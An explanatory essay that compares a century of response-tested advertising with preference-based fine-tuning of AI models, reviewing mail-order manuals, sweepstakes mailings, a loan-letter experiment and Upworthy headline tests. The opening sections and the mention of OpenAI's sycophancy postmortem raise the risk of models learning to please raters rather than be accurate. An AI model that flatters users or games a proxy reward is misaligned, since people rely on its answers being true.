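# What Response-Tested Advertising Selected For, and What That Predicts for AI Models Trained on Human Preferences

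## What does it mean to optimize a message against measured response?

In response-tested advertising, the advertiser chooses the wording by experiment. The advertiser shows different versions of a letter, headline or web page to different people, counts the replies, clicks or donations each one brings in, and uses the version with the highest count for everyone else. Mail-order firms were tracing replies to particular advertisements by the first decade of the twentieth century. Websites now run the same kind of comparison automatically.

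Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar. Once a model can produce fluent text, they train it further to give the answers people prefer. This is called preference-based fine-tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Advertisers and AI companies both select wording by how an audience reacts to it. Advertisers have done this for more than a century, so anyone who suspects that models will learn to sound right instead of being right can study a long precedent. How useful that precedent is depends on how the two procedures work.

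### The advertiser's loop

A mail-order firm first had to know which advertisement had produced a given reply. It used a key, a mark that came back with the reply. *The Advertiser's Handbook* (1922) reproduces coupons marked "KS10" for one magazine and "Cos. Oct." for the October *Cosmopolitan*. When a reader mailed in the coupon, the office credited the inquiry to the right advertisement. Firms without room for a coupon in their advertisement varied their address, printing 150 Main Street in one magazine and 152 in the next, or made up a box number. Some inquiries always arrived without the key. The handbook advised dividing these in proportion, so that a magazine that regularly produced 20% of inquiries got credit for 20% of the unmarked ones.

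Keys made it possible to compare versions. In his manual *Scientific Advertising*, the American copywriter Hopkins (1923) described a magazine publisher who mailed letters by the million. Before mailing five million, the publisher might test twenty-five versions on a thousand prospects each and work out what each version's results would cost. If none looked profitable, the publisher could drop the plan. Otherwise, the publisher sent the most profitable one to the full list.

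Direct marketers call the best-performing version so far the control. According to the trade guide *How to Run a Direct Mail Test to Increase ROI* (2024), a mailing becomes the control after it has succeeded repeatedly without changes, and marketers then keep testing variations to try to beat it. Hopkins described a man selling a five-dollar article who was paying 85 cents in advertising for each reply. A second writer offered an advertisement he thought was better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version brought in replies at an average of 41 cents each for two years. In these terms, the 85-cent advertisement was the control, the $14.20 challenger failed, and the 41-cent challenger became the new control.

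These tests work only if the groups are comparable. If version A runs in one magazine and version B in another, a difference in replies may come from the readers rather than the advertisements. *The Advertiser's Handbook* suggested trying each version in a separate city, using two cities of similar size with the same class of people, but this helps only as far as the cities match. The split-run test was better. The ARF, an advertising research body, defines it as a test in which the two versions appear in different copies of the same issue of a publication. Ogilvy, in *Ogilvy on Advertising*, credited Richard Stanton with inventing it and described its usual form. Half the circulation gets one headline and half gets the other, both advertisements end by offering a free sample, and the headline that draws more requests wins.

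A letter can also win by chance. Suppose each of the publisher's twenty-five letters would, in the long run, draw replies from 2% of readers. A thousand copies of each would bring in 20 replies on average, but the most successful letter would typically get about 29 by luck alone. The publisher would then choose a letter that was no better than the rest. Retesting the control guards against this, and so does a statistical check on the difference. IBM's *Control Package Test*, a routine in software for marketers, runs this check on a mailing that sends one group the existing package and another the new one.

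On the web, the same loop is called an A/B test. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes the simplest case, in which half of a site's users see the existing system and half see it with one change. Software records what both groups do, and the experimenters compare the results at the end. The existing version is called the control, even if it has not beaten a series of earlier versions. No one has to print a key, because the server records which version it sent to each user. The Upworthy Research Archive holds more than 27,000 such tests, which the media site Upworthy ran between early 2013 and April 2015. Each test compared bundles of a headline and an image, and the archive lists how many people saw each bundle and how many clicked. Automation does not guarantee comparable groups. In 2024 the archive's team reported evidence of faulty randomization in 22% of the tests,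 though, working with researchers from six earlier studies, it found that no published finding was materially affected.

### What the advertiser counts

The loop keeps whichever message scores best on the chosen measure, and many measures are possible. For example, two hypothetical emails might each go to 100,000 people.

| Counted thing | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | 24,000 | 20,000 |
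| Clicks | 3,600 | 3,000 |
| Orders | 600 | 500 |
| Orders net of refunds | 400 | 460 |
| Buyers who order again within a year | 80 | 150 |

The response rate is the share of people shown a message who take the action being counted. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by the number of times a message was displayed. The response rate for orders is 0.6% for Version A and 0.5% for Version B. An advertiser who judges by opens, clicks or orders would keep Version A, but would choose Version B after waiting to count refunds.

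Waiting for later results takes time and leaves the tester with smaller counts. The gap of 600 clicks is far larger than luck would plausibly produce, while the gap of 60 unrefunded orders is borderline. A small test can therefore separate two versions by clicks long before it can separate them by satisfied customers, which gives the tester a sound statistical reason to choose the shallower measure.

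As early as 1908, Truman A. De Weese warned beginners about keyed advertisements in A. W. Shaw Company's *How to Plan an Advertising Campaign*, because the magazine that brings the most inquiries does not always bring the most sales. He wrote that some readers send for free booklets out of habit. *The History of Copytesting* reports that the maker of Ipana toothpaste later surveyed its coupon returns and found that the great majority came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used the product. Hopkins accepted that inquiries were an unreliable guide to sales and based his final conclusions on cost per customer or per dollar of sale.

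Online experimenters have the same trouble. They call the measure that decides a test the overall evaluation criterion. *Introduction and Motivation* says that it must be measurable while the test is running, and that experimenters must believe it drives the organization's long-term goals. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues describe choosing this criterion as one of the key challenges, since a short-term change in a metric may not predict the long-term effect.

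### The model trainer's loop

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. The trainer has it write two answers to the same question and shows both to a rater, a person paid to judge answers according to instructions. The rater picks the better one.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question of how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives four short steps, and Answer B gives the same steps after two paragraphs on the chemistry of pigments. The rater picks A, and the trainer stores the pair and the choice with many thousands of others.

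Raters are too slow to judge every answer that the model will write during training, so the trainer builds a substitute for them. This is the reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The trainer fits it with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that a rater picks A over B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two answers, and exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change P. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is ahead by one point, and 88% when A is ahead by two.

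Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.4. The formula gives a 45% chance that the rater picks A. The rater did pick A, so the fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to raise A's score relative to B's. It does this across all the stored pairs to find the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Say A ends at 1.3 and B at 0.3. The gap is now one point and the predicted chance is 73%, meaning that about three raters in four would be expected to prefer the short answer.

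Now the trainer returns to the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. What the procedure tries to raise is the average, over many questions and answers, of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is the model's answer and r(y) is the score for that answer. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start of training. The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as π(y) rises above π₀(y). β (beta) is a positive number that the trainer chooses to set how strongly the penalty counts against the score. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different text are unreliable.

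Lowering β makes the model favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. If A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model gave each half the time, the best trade-off between score and penalty with β at 1 would be to give A 73% of the time, which matches the raters' predicted preference. With β at 0.5 it would be 88%, and with β at 0.25 it would be 98%. The model can therefore end up giving A almost every time even though about a quarter of raters prefer B.

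Commercial practice is more complicated than this outline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle of writing, scoring and updating for ChatGPT, but with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. One 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also runs an A/B test on a small number of users before it releases a new version, which adds the kind of response test advertisers use to the training cycle.

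### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Coupon counts and reward-model scores are both proxies, meaning measured quantities that stand in for what someone actually wants. Clicks, for example, stand in for satisfied customers, and a rater's approval stands in for a correct answer. Using a proxy is reasonable because customer satisfaction is slow and costly to observe, and a rater may have no way to check whether an answer is true.

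Selecting hard on a proxy is dangerous because a measure tends to stop tracking what you want once you make it the target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Among a firm's ordinary mailings, those with more clicks may well bring more sales. But if the firm writes a hundred versions and keeps the most-clicked, it will tend to pick one whose clicks come partly from people who were never going to buy. Hopkins warned of this problem with "blind" headlines, which hide the subject and may attract many times as many readers, most of them hopeless prospects.

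The surplus clicks might come from a falsehood, but they might also come from a puzzle, a pretty picture or the word "free", and Goodhart's law does not predict which. We need evidence to tell whether they come from misleading people, and people can be misled in several different ways.

### Exaggeration, urgency cues and selective claims

Exaggeration means claiming more than the facts support, even if no single sentence is false. An example is printing "Supreme in quality" on a soap whose rivals are just as good. A researcher can establish exaggeration only by comparing the claim with the facts about the product.

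An urgency cue is wording or design that presses the reader to act now, such as a deadline, a countdown or a low-stock notice. Hopkins recommended offers that expire on a certain date, to overcome the reader's tendency to delay. Such a deadline can be genuine, so a test in which deadlines raise orders is not evidence that testing rewards untruth. The test may not show extra sales either, since some of those buyers might have ordered a month later anyway. The only way to find out is to keep counting orders well past the deadline.

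A selective claim is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Hopkins had a laboratory measure a drink at 425 calories a pint, so the advertiser could correctly say that a pint equaled six eggs "in calories of nutriment". But sugar water of the right strength would also match the eggs in calories, and a reader who thinks of eggs as protein may get the wrong idea of the drink. A fact-checker checking an advertisement sentence by sentence will miss claims like this. Finding them requires knowing what the advertiser omitted and, preferably, having some evidence of what readers understood.

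A single letter can contain all of these, and a test scores the whole letter. If a version with a boast and a deadline beats a version with neither, the advertiser can't tell from the count which of them increased the response. The fact that tested advertising is full of boasts is only weak evidence that testing favors them, because untested advertising may be just as full of them. Showing that testing is responsible requires comparing winners with losers in the same tests, or advertisers who test with similar ones who don't.

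## What did mail-order and direct-mail testing keep?

Almost everything outsiders know about the results of print testing comes from manuals that the testers wrote for other advertisers. The most famous of these, by Hopkins, warns against boasting and has a chapter on how exact facts help sell products.

Hopkins worked for the agency Lord & Thomas and had written patent-medicine copy earlier in his career. He presented his rules as the result of traced returns, but his evidence for them is uneven. Sometimes he described a comparison between two versions, and elsewhere he reported that a client's sales rose after a change of copy, which is much weaker evidence.

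### Exact figures against boasts

Hopkins thought superlatives such as "Best in the world" usually did damage, because they led readers to discount everything else in the advertisement. He expected readers to be more likely to believe a specific claim, because it had to be either true or a lie, and they assumed that a good magazine would not print a lie. For example, readers are left in some doubt when an advertiser says that a tungsten lamp gives more light than a carbon one, but if he says it gives three and one-third times the light, they conclude that someone has measured it.

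Hopkins describes a mail-order clothing firm that used the slogan "Lowest prices in America" until its rivals copied it. The firm then guaranteed to undersell any other dealer, and the rivals copied that too. Finally it announced, "Our net profit is 3 per cent", and the next year its business saw what he called a sensational increase. He reported a similar increase for a razor maker that replaced the usual promise of a quick shave with the promise of a 78-second shave.

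These are before-and-after stories. Hopkins did not report any side-by-side test of the old and new slogans on comparable readers, so the clothing firm may have grown for other reasons. He wrote that a definite statement is "many times as effective" as a vague one, but the chapter gives no reply counts to support this.

An exact figure can also be less informative than it looks. Hopkins thought a firm earning a 3% profit must obviously have minimum prices. But suppose one firm spends $9.70 to supply a dress and sells it for $10, while a more efficient rival spends $8.50 and charges $9.35. The first firm earns 3% and the second about 9%, so the slogan could be accurate and still lead customers to the more expensive shop.

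The beer campaign that Hopkins described has the same problem. Brewers had spent millions calling their beer "pure", with no effect. One brewer, which Hopkins later identified as Schlitz, instead showed the plate-glass room where the beer cooled in filtered air. It told readers that machines washed the bottles four times and that the yeast came out of 1,018 experiments. Hopkins called it the greatest success ever made in beer advertising, and admitted that any brewer could have made the same claims. Readers learned something true about how beer is made, but the claim was selective because they could also conclude that other brewers were less careful.

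Experts, not customers, checked the facts at Hopkins's agency. The agency often hired chemists to test doubtful claims, and in technical fields an expert had to approve every advertisement. Hopkins explained that a false claim could "prove a boomerang" and get the advertisement barred from good publications. He added that makers often turned out to be wrong about things they had asserted for years. Those makers had kept selling all that time, so sales alone had not exposed the errors.

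### Samples and trial offers

The manual's advice on samples gives a better reason to think testing sometimes favored honest sellers. A free sample or trial raises checkability, how easily the audience can find out whether a claim is true. A soap that dries on the face will disappoint anyone who tries it, however good the advertisement.

Hopkins reported that trial offers did very well. One advertiser had trouble selling an electric motor for sewing machines, so he offered people a week's free use at home, with a man to show them how it worked. About nine in ten of these trials led to sales. Other sellers had long promised to return the customer's money after a week, but Hopkins wrote that "Pay in a week if you like them" proved many times as impressive, presumably because the buyer no longer had to trust the seller to give a refund.

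He also reported how small changes to a sample offer affected the cost of each reply. Charging ten cents for the sample could raise that cost by 40 cents to a dollar, so the advertiser lost money by charging. For one product, sample requests by mail cost an average of 70 cents each, but the same ads brought in requests for 18 to 22 cents each when people could hand in the coupon at a local store.

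These figures mostly measure convenience and the pull of the word "free". A good product gains from a trial only if the advertiser also counts later purchases, as Hopkins advised. An advertiser who counts only requests for samples has no reason to care whether the sample is good. Trials also work less well for products whose effects are slow or hard to notice. Hopkins observed that if you hand people five identical articles and point out some qualities in one, everyone will find those qualities and choose that one.

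### Headlines and the choice of appeal

The largest differences in the manual come from headlines. Hopkins had keyed returns for nearly two thousand headlines on one product, all above nearly identical text, and the returns varied enormously. He wrote that a new headline commonly multiplied returns by five or ten. Luck does not produce gaps that large unless the number of returns is tiny.

Much of the difference came from which benefit the headline mentioned. Hopkins said that tests would probably show making teeth look better to be many times as strong an appeal for a toothpaste as preventing decay, and that the most successful toothpaste advertiser never put tooth troubles in a headline. He held that people will do much to cure a trouble but little to prevent one. Another test put the cost of persuading someone to take up tooth-brushing at $20 to $25, far more than the new customer would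 ever spend, so the maker gave the subject "not one line in any ad".

This didn't require exaggeration. The advertiser had several true claims to choose from, and counting responses selected the most popular one over the one that mattered most to health. Decades later, Ogilvy wrote that helping to select the promise was the most valuable contribution research makes to advertising. He preferred to choose it with a split-run test rather than by asking consumers to rate a list of promises.

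John Caples, a copywriter who became famous in the 1920s for a mail-order advertisement for piano lessons, collected results of this kind in *Tested Advertising Methods* (1932). He divided successful headlines into those that appeal to the reader's self-interest, those that give news and those that arouse curiosity, and ranked them in that order. He advised against relying on curiosity alone and liked headlines that suggested a quick and easy way to get something. In his most extreme case, one advertisement sold 19½ times as much as another of the same size in the same publication, which he attributed to its using the right appeal.

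Most of his headline comparisons are much closer than that. Three of them show how different the reasons for winning could be.

| Losing headline | Winning headline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repair cars quickly, easily, right | Fix cars quickly, easily, right | 20% |
| Save one gallon in every ten | Car owners! Save one gallon of gas in every ten | 20% |
| Hay Fever | Dry Up Hay Fever | 28% (380 sample requests against 297) |

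The first winner uses a plainer word. In the second, readers can see who the advertisement is for and what they will save. Both changes make the message clearer without strengthening the claim. The third winner adds a promise. Whether that promise is exaggerated depends on what the product did for hay fever, which can't be determined from the number of sample requests.

The hay fever result is also the only one of the three that a reader can check for chance, because Caples gave no counts for the other two. If both headlines had been equally good and had reached comparable groups, a gap of 83 requests would occur about once in 700 tests. A 20% gain meets the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the losing headline drew at least about 210 replies, and a small newspaper advertisement could easily have drawn fewer.

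### Who kept the record

Missing counts would matter less if the authors had published all their tests. Suppose an agency tests a thousand pairs of equally good headlines, and each headline draws about 200 replies. Luck alone will put one headline ahead by 20% or more in roughly one pair in fifteen. The agency would have more than sixty impressive examples, enough to fill a book, and readers would never see the other nine hundred or so pairs.

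These writers had reasons to choose their examples carefully. Hopkins sold an agency's services, and his manual repeatedly urges advertisers to consult experienced men. Several of his stories support that advice. In one, a seller of books for businessmen was losing money on impressive-looking advertisements until a second expert suggested offering to print the buyer's name on each book in gilt. With almost no other change, the books sold in the hundreds of thousands. Hopkins did report failures. One man paid for 50% more space to add a row of chickens to his incubator advertisement and got no extra sales. But the people who fail in the manual tend to be those who ignored the kind of advice Hopkins was selling.

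A subtler problem is survivorship, drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. Hopkins reasoned that a mail-order advertisement that keeps running must be paying, and is probably the best of many the advertiser compared. He therefore told readers to study these advertisements and copy their features. One of his examples was the Mead Cycle Company, whose owner had tested advertisements against each other for years and said he would not change a single word for $10,000.

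The first step of this argument is reasonable, since few firms will pay for years for an advertisement they know is losing money. Hopkins's next step, from the whole advertisement to its parts, is weaker. He noted that mail-order advertisements always use small type and concluded that this "proves conclusively that larger type does not pay". If every mail-order advertisement used small type, the failures did too, so we can't learn from the survivors whether it helped.

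The same doubt applies to his rule on length. Mail-order sellers had a motto, "The more you tell the more you sell", and Hopkins wrote that it had never failed in any test that he knew of. He gave a good reason, which was that only interested people read an advertisement, and someone about to spend a lot of money will read a great deal. But this supports long copy for expensive purchases by mail, where there is no salesman to answer questions, much more than for chewing gum, for which Hopkins himself thought one sentence might be enough.

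So the manuals are fairly good evidence that the choice of appeal made a large difference, and that advertisers who counted replies could do well without superlatives. But they are poor evidence of how often exaggeration won, because an author who wanted advertising to seem respectable would probably have said little about those cases.

### Two kinds of winning letter

In a letter, an advertiser could sound like a particular person. Hopkins described two neighboring firms that sold clothes on installments to poor young women. One made a bare business offer. The other put a "motherly, dignified, capable woman" in charge and had her sign every advertisement and letter. She wrote to the customers as a friend who knew what it meant to be unable to dress well. The men who financed the firm stayed in the background, and the rival firm soon closed. Elsewhere, Hopkins called her a "created personality".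 He wanted appeals to seem to come from the heart rather than look "created, studied, artificial". A fact-checker might find no factual errors in such a letter, although much of its effect came from a friendship the firm had designed.

The best-known American sales letter of the later twentieth century used a story in a similar way. Martin Conroy wrote it for the *Wall Street Journal*, which mailed it from 1975 until 2003. It begins with two young men who graduate from the same college on the same afternoon. Twenty-five years later they are still much alike and work for the same company, where one manages a small department and the other is president. Conroy attributes the difference to what each man knows and how he uses it, then introduces the newspaper as a source of useful knowledge.

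Conroy wrote that he could not promise readers instant success, only that they would find the newspaper interesting, reliable and useful. A new subscriber could judge that within weeks. The story suggests much more, because it encourages a reader who wants to be president of the company to think that the newspaper helps people get there, although the letter never claims that it does.

Direct marketers have credited the letter with around $2 billion in subscriptions, but that figure includes subscriptions that the next-best letter would also have sold. The length of the letter's run is better evidence. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has every reason to replace a letter when it finds a stronger one, so nearly three decades of use make it likely that a restrained claim held up well against whatever alternatives the *Journal* tried. This is still only one case, and people remember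 it partly because it was unusual.

Sweepstakes mailings lasted for decades too. Two American companies, Publishers Clearing House and American Family Publishers, sold magazine subscriptions by mailing entries to a prize draw. They could not require a purchase, because a draw that people must pay to enter is a lottery, and private lotteries were illegal. The mailings therefore had to offer free entry while encouraging people to order.

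The package announced in large type that the recipient, addressed by name, had won millions of dollars, then added in smaller type the condition that the recipient must hold and return the winning number. Inside were sheets of magazine stamps that people could tear off and stick on a form, so that ordering felt like part of entering. One American Family Publishers mailing presented a conditional claim as fact and added urgency by telling people that they and one other person had been issued the winning number, and that whoever returned it first would get the whole $11 million.

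Several recipients, many of them elderly, flew to Tampa, Florida, where American Family Publishers received its entries, to collect prizes they had not won. Others ordered magazine after magazine because they thought buying improved their chances. In March 1999 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Susan Collins, held hearings at which recipients and their relatives described losing thousands of dollars.

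Congress passed the Deceptive Mail Prevention and Enforcement Act later that year. The law requires sweepstakes mailings to give the odds of winning and to state prominently that no purchase is necessary and that buying will not improve the recipient's chances. Senders may not tell people they have won unless they have. The law also gave the Postal Service power to subpoena records and seek civil penalties.

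Without the companies' own test results, the case can't show that a plainer version had lost. It does show that orders counted the same whether people wanted a magazine or thought ordering would improve their chances of winning the prize.

Waiting for later results would not necessarily have helped. Advertisers usually treat a repeat order as a sign of a satisfied customer, but the people most misled into believing that orders improved their chances of winning could be the most loyal buyers. Buyers can tell a razor is bad by using it, but losing did not show them that this belief was wrong, because most people who enter a fair draw also lose.

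### A randomized test of loan letters

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) gives a cleaner comparison, because its researchers were not selling copywriting and reported the features that failed as well as those that worked. They worked with a South African consumer lender that mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients and randomly varied the interest rate, the letter's content and the application deadline at the same time. Roughly one recipient in twelve applied.

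Because the researchers varied the interest rate, from 3.25% to 11.75% a month, they could express the effect of wording in money. If cutting the rate by a certain amount draws as many extra applicants as adding a photograph, the photograph is worth that much to the lender. Most copy tests show that one version beat another, but not how the gain compares with the gain from offering people a better deal.

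Three features had large effects. Demand rose when the letter showed fewer examples of possible loans, when it did not suggest a particular use for the money, and when it included a photograph of an attractive woman. Each raised demand about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, for example from 8% a month to 6%. The researchers found it difficult to predict which features would matter, which supports Hopkins and Caples, who insisted on testing over opinion.

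The results fit some of the manuals' other rules less well. Letters with fewer examples did better, even though they gave the borrower less to read and compare, which goes against the mail-order motto about telling more. The borrowers were former clients, so they may have needed less explanation than strangers would. The photograph contained no information about the loan. The researchers concluded that the content worked mainly by appealing to intuition rather than to reasoning.

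None of the three winning changes introduced a false or stronger claim. A lender that kept them would have sent a letter as accurate as before, but no more helpful to someone deciding whether to borrow. This was a single experiment designed by economists, so it doesn't show what letter a lender would end up with after years of testing each winner against new versions. It does show that a response test can select for something unrelated to the merits of the offer, and that the effect can be as large as that of a price cut borrowers would notice.

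The South African mailing's results on deadlines also went against Hopkins's advice to put an expiry date on offers. Demand rose strongly when people had longer to apply, perhaps partly because they had more days on which they might need a loan or have time to visit a branch. Either way, a lender that shortened its deadlines to follow the manuals would have lost customers.

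## What did headline tests on the web keep?

The print manuals left out most reply counts and an unknown number of tests. The Upworthy archive includes the counts for every headline the site tested between January 2013 and April 2015, including the losing ones.

Upworthy started in 2012 to draw large audiences to "stuff that matters", and it presented itself as a positive news outlet. Its staff repackaged videos and other material they found online, so much of their work went into the headline.

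### How a test ran

Upworthy's writers often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Nieman Lab quotes the company's advice to them that number 24 "will suck" but number 25 will be "a gift from the headline gods". Editors combined the most promising few with images to make packages, which the site tested against each other, usually in a sidebar next to another article.

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports that editors then watched the counts come in and stopped the test when they thought they had enough data. They could choose a package for the whole site, or write new ones and test again. They did not always choose the most-clicked package, so a study of clicks shows what the tests favored but only roughly what Upworthy published.

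The full archive has 32,487 tests, including some that the team at first held back. The team initially released only 4,873 for exploration. To use a larger set of 22,743, researchers had to submit their hypotheses and methods for review before they saw the data. This kept them from searching thousands of tests for a striking result and then presenting it as a prediction.

Individual tests were small. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on designing better headline tests, reports an average of 4.64 packages per test, each shown 3,569 times and clicked 54 times. In tests that small, luck alone would typically put one of several equally good packages about 15% above the average, so many of Upworthy's winners may have been no better than the headlines they beat. Luck matters much less when researchers combine thousands of tests.

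The faulty randomization probably came from a web cache, a system that stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic. Matias (2024) thinks the cache showed everyone the same package for a while and then switched everyone to the next one. The fault did not materially change any finding published by 2024.

### Negative words

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the larger set of 22,743 tests, which included about 105,000 headlines, 5.7 million clicks and more than 370 million displays. Many of those tests varied only the image, leaving 12,448 that could be used to compare headlines.

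The researchers counted words from a standard list of 744 negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". They compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and reading difficulty. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%.

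Those percentages are relative to an average CTR of 1.39%, so 100,000 displays of an average headline would bring 1,390 clicks. Adding a negative word would raise that to about 1,422, or one extra click for every 3,100 displays. Upworthy would have had to show each headline about two million times to detect a gain that small reliably in a single test of two headlines, so no editor could have learned of it from one story's dashboard.

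The type of negative emotion mattered too. Using a second word list, Robertson and colleagues found that words linked to sadness raised CTR and words linked to joy lowered it, as they had predicted. Fear words lowered CTR and anger words had no clear effect, although they had expected both to raise it. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and clicking is private.

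*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to compare 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair sharing a story and image, and examined which features the winners tended to have. Negative words again helped, while positive words had no significant effect. The estimates imply that a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise similar headline without one about 54% of the time. Using "I" or "me" raises the chance of winning to 56%, while "we" or "our" lowers it to 46%.

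Using all their wording features together, they predicted the winner correctly 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Even for the pairs with the widest gaps in CTR, they reached only 58%. So negative wording does win more often, but it is a weak predictor of whether a particular headline will win.

### Negative words about whom?

Headlines that combine negative language with language about group identity get more clicks than headlines with only one of the two. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines with 164 million displays in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025). Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, which is close to the sum of the separate effects.

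The table converts both sets of results into clicks, assuming a starting click rate of 1.39% for each. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the figures from Robertson and colleagues are for one added word, while those from Rasmussen and colleagues are for a headline that contains any amount of a type of language.

| Study | Wording | Change in CTR | Clicks per 100,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
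| Robertson and colleagues | Average headline | none | 1,390 |
| Robertson and colleagues | One more positive word | −1.0% | 1,376 |
| Robertson and colleagues | One more negative word | +2.3% | 1,422 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Negative language only | +4.3% | 1,450 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Identity language only | +5.9% | 1,472 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Both | +9.9% | 1,528 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Negative about the reader's own group | +1.6% | 1,412 |
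| Rasmussen and colleagues | Negative about another group | +14.1% | 1,586 |

The last two rows are the most troubling. A writer who wants clicks gains far more from criticizing people outside the audience's group than people inside it. The writer can do this just by picking stories and details in which the other group looks bad. The headlines would then be selective even if each one were accurate.

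All of these estimates share a weakness, which is that the headlines Upworthy tested against each other usually differed in many ways at once. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The alternative asked people who support the troops to give up twelve minutes, and got 0.21%. The winner is more negative, but it also gives the reader a much better idea of the subject. Gligorić and colleagues argue that adjusting for several features at once deals with this, because the features they measured were nearly uncorrelated, but the adjustment doesn't help with features nobody measured.

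### Leaving information out

Upworthy became famous for the curiosity-gap headline, which leaves out something the reader wants to know and can find out only by clicking. An early success came from replacing the video caption "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video got 17 million views.

Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether curiosity headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine results, of which three favored headlines that summarize the story, two favored curiosity headlines and four were inconclusive. They suspected that the answer depended on how vague the headlines already were, because people may lose interest when they learn too little or nearly everything from a headline.

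To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. On the five-point scale they used, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. They gave names of people, places and organizations a 5, then averaged each headline's word scores. These averages agreed reasonably well with the judgments of 176 human raters (a correlation of 0.61). They then compared headlines that had the same image in 8,977 tests.

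In the vaguest 8.7% of tests, the more concrete headlines got more clicks. In the most concrete 50.9%, they got fewer, and in the tests in between there was no significant difference. At the vague extreme, the estimated click-through rate was 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. At the concrete extreme, it was 1.06% for a more concrete headline and 1.17% for a less concrete one.

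Upworthy's writers could therefore lose clicks by being too vague, but in far more tests they lost clicks by being too concrete. This may be partly because people often reached the site by clicking an Upworthy headline on social media, so those who disliked the style were less likely to be there. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias say they can't rule this out.

In one test, for a story about a young girl's reaction to some cartoons, a headline that withheld the subject beat one that exaggerated it. The winner, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (typo in the original), mentions neither the child nor the cartoons and had a click-through rate of 1.10%. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" got 0.83%. The headline with the grandest claim, that the girl's words revealed something "incredibly troubling" about the world, came last with 0.66%.

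Hopkins had warned against blind headlines, but he judged an advertisement by its sales, whereas Upworthy's tests counted only clicks. A reader who closed the page after five seconds counted as much as one who watched the whole video, so the tests gave editors no reason to avoid disappointing people.

### Simple words

Some of the traits that won were harmless or even helpful. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, scored headlines for simplicity based on common words, readability, informal style and length. Simpler headlines tended to get more clicks both in more than 22,000 Upworthy tests and in 7,371 tests that the *Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022.

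The tendency was very weak. Differences in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in CTR differences at the *Post* and about 0.05% at Upworthy. Gligorić and colleagues used a narrower measure of readability and found no significant effect. Still, even a slight preference for plain writing would be a point in favor of testing, because a publisher can simplify a headline without making it less accurate.

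Shulman and colleagues also asked professional writers, many of them journalists, to guess which of two *Post* headlines had won, and the writers did no better than chance. The economists who worked on the South African loan letters also had trouble predicting what would work.

Longer headlines also did better at Upworthy, which fits the mail-order motto about telling more. But the more concrete headlines did worse in about half of the tests that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias studied, so readers there seem to have liked extra words more than extra facts.

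*The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) is the widest survey of features, covering cognitive, motivational, emotional and grammatical features of the Upworthy headlines. In an early draft (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2021), they chose candidates from earlier research, including mentions of health or money, sensory words, and pronouns like "this" or "he" that refer to something the headline hasn't explained. In the published version, they conclude that such features do affect clicks overall, but that earlier research and industry advice were not always a useful guide to whether a given feature would help or hurt. The archive therefore doesn't support a simple rule that more emotion or more mystery always gets more clicks.

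### Did testing make headlines more negative over time?

Negative words win tests, but the claim that testing made the news more negative needs separate evidence, because a test only compares the headlines that people write for it.

The pair results suggest that the selection was weak. In about 31% of the pairs that Gligorić and colleagues studied, only one of the two headlines had negative words, and that headline would win about 54% of the time. If Upworthy had always published the winner of each pair instead of picking at random, the share of its headlines with a negative word would have risen by about 1.4 percentage points.

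In direct mail, small gains like this can build up from one control to the next. Upworthy's writers had no control to build on, because each story needed new headlines and a winning headline was useless once people lost interest in the story. Negativity could build up only if writers noticed what won and wrote more of it, but the effect of a single negative word was too small to notice in ordinary tests. Writers could more easily have picked up a whole style, such as the curiosity gap, whose successes were famous.

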